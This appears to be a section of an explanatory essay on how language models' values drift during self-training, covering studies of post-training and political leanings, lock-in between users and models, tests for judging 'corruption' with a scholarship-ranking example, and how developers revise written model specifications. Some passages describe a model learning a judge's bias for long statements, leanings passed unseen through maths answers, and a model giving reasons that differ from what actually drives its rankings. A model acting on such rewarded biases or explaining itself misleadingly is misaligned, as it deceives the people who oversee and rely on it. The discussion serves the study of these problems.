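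Training can also favor one group's views over another's. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that matched each group from 0% to 100%. On questions that the training covered, models that answered directly tended to exaggerate any imbalance in the examples, while models that reasoned before answering stayed much closer to the examples' proportions.

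Liu and colleagues did not feed the models' answers back into training. If someone did, training on direct answers could turn a modest majority into near-unanimity over several rounds, because each model would exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. Training on reasoned answers might preserve the mixture for longer.

Views can also spread through data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections, covering school maths, general knowledge and common sense. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up their teachers' leanings in every combination tested. In a self-training loop, a shifted value could therefore reach the next model through maths solutions in which a reviewer would find nothing wrong. The experiment used different models as teachers and students, so it does not show how strong the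 effect would be when a model teaches its own successor.

The experiments show that broad pretraining does not prevent a model's expressed values from changing. They do not show that a word has changed its meaning. A model that becomes neutral about immigration may still interpret "fair" exactly as before.

### Three tests of corruption

Whether such a change counts as corruption depends on the standard. Three are worth comparing:

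- Under the starting-point test, a change is corruption if the system now applies the concept differently from its original version.
- Under the endorsement test, a change is corruption if people who knew the relevant facts and had thought about them would reject it.
- Under the reasons test, a change is corruption if it came about through something that has no bearing on the concept, such as the length of an answer.

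Suppose a university uses a model to rank scholarship applicants fairly. At first, the model ranks applicants with the same marks equally. After several rounds of training on its own rankings, it ranks applicants who held a job while studying above others with the same marks.

This could have happened in two ways. In one, the training data included the later results of past scholarship holders, and those who had worked did better than their marks predicted. In the other, applicants with jobs happened to write longer personal statements, the model's judge gave higher scores to long statements, and each round strengthened that bias. The two histories might produce identical rankings for this year's applicants.

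| What happened | Starting-point test | Endorsement test | Reasons test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned from later results | Corruption | Acceptable if informed people think jobs should count | Acceptable |
| The model learned to favour long statements | Corruption | May look acceptable to people who see only this year's rankings | Corruption |
| The model never changed | Acceptable | Flawed if informed people think jobs should count | No change to assess |

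The starting-point test is the easiest to apply because it requires only a fixed set of cases and the original model's answers, not a definition of fairness. But it treats the two histories alike and counts every improvement as corruption.

The endorsement test allows for changes that improve a system's values. To apply it, the university could show a panel how past scholarship holders did and ask whether jobs should count. Even well-informed panel members might disagree with each other, because some people think scholarships should reward marks alone. The panel could also mistakenly approve the model that favours long statements, and notice only when an applicant with a long statement and no job rose up the list.

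Changing one detail at a time would expose that mistake sooner. If lengthening a statement raises an applicant's rank but adding a job to a short statement doesn't, the model is responding to length. This is a practical way to apply the reasons test, but the test has a deeper problem. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not there is a good reason for it. Under a strict reading of the test, every value a model acquires in training might therefore count as corruption, including the original one.

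A more workable version is based on what the model responds to after the change, not on how its weights moved. Someone still has to decide which considerations bear on fairness, so the panel's disagreement remains. The model's explanation cannot settle this either, because a model could cite applicants' jobs while ranking their applications by length.

In practice, the starting-point test is most useful for finding where a concept has moved. People can then use the other two tests to decide whether to reverse the change.

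### When the starting values are flawed

Treating every departure from the original values as corruption is a problem if those values were wrong. If the scholarship model had always ranked applicants from rural schools too low, strictly anchoring later versions to the original would preserve that fault.

Bhatia and colleagues used such an anchor when they trained a model with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The training included a KL penalty for diverging from the model's earlier version. The model's stance on immigration barely changed, whether the new data favoured support or opposition. Such a penalty hinders a correction as much as a corruption. The 2010 version of NELL had a similar fault when it kept "Los Angeles county" as a city because it had recorded that belief first.

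Even without a strict anchor, an early skew can be hard to remove. Liu and colleagues gave 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, then trained each copy further on various mixtures of opinions. Training the copies to imitate a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning from all 11. DPO on a balanced mixture barely changed their leanings, and removing an extreme leaning took a clear majority of opposing opinions. For some starting leanings, no mixture restored balance when the training sequence included GRPO, another reinforcement learning method.

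A correction may also be less secure than a view the model has held from the start. Liu and colleagues compared models that had moved from a Republican to a Democratic leaning with models that had leaned Democratic throughout, then trained both on Republican answers. In models with three earlier stages of training, this reversed 83% of the Democratic answers in the first group and 28% in the second. In models with two earlier stages, the figures were 37% and 26%.

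### Lock-in between people and models

A flawed belief can also become fixed across a population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a set of beliefs becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle or disappear. It describes a loop in which users learn from a model and developers train the model on what users believe. The users and the model each treat the other as an independent source, so both count the same evidence repeatedly.

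In their mathematical version, one AI and a number of users try to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. The group almost surely fails to settle on the true value if:

number of users × λ1 × λ2 > 1

Here λ1 is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ2 is the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means full trust. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the number of users times the two weights is 1.21. Each time beliefs pass from the users to the AI and back, the total weight of an old measurement across the users grows by that factor. After 20 rounds, the measurement counts about 45 times. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and cannot outweigh the early ones, so the early errors persist while confidence keeps rising. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the weight of old measurements shrinks and the group converges on the truth.

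Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, so the threshold may be harder to cross with millions of users than it looks. Their equations leave out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI gains independently of people.

They simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small GPT model, each playing a person with an opinion. The copies consulted a supposed expert that only summarised their views. On one topic, opinions had split into two camps but were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. In records of real chatbot use, the variety of concepts in people's messages dropped after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version might also attract different users or encourage different tasks.

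Lock-in would weaken the endorsement test. If the scholarship panel had learned its view of fairness from the model, its approval would no longer be an outside check. Labels people made before using the model would be more independent, but also more likely to be out of date.

### Who can revise the reference

Leading developers treat their models' intended values as open to revision. Askell and colleagues expect that parts of their constitution for Claude will later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong", and they plan to revise it. Because imperfect training could produce a model with harmful values, they want people to be able to find and correct such faults. They ask Claude not to undermine that oversight, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. They have in mind a standard for the model's values that only people can change.

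Anthropic explains its reasons for most of the rules it gives Claude, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree. This is close in spirit to the reasons test. But agreement from a model trained on these explanations is weak evidence that the reasons are good, because the training would tend to produce agreement whether or not they were.

According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to write training data and to rank possible responses. This is self-training with a written reference, though the model's interpretation of the text could still shift, as it could with a rubric. The constitution also lists several Claude models among its authors, so it is not wholly independent of the models it shapes.

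OpenAI likewise describes its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as evolving, with a process for changing individual parts. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. The respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. This is a rough version of the endorsement test, because a survey records what people think now, which may differ from what they would think with more information.

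Revising the Spec makes it harder to compare models' compliance. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of cases and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The Spec has changed substantially since 2024, so some of GPT-4o's shortfall may come from rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. Scoring each model against both the current Spec and the one in force at its release would separate changes in the models from changes in the Spec.

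Without a written standard, a comparison can show that two models' values differ but not whether anyone intended the difference. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 conversations to place Claude models on four scales, such as one running from emotional warmth to rigour. A difference between two of these models could be deliberate, because Anthropic varies how it trains their character.

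Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the constitution does not specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve a change. If a developer recorded the date of each revision, the reasons for it and who approved it, and kept the old test cases, later reviewers could check whether a shift in a model's values resulted from a decision.
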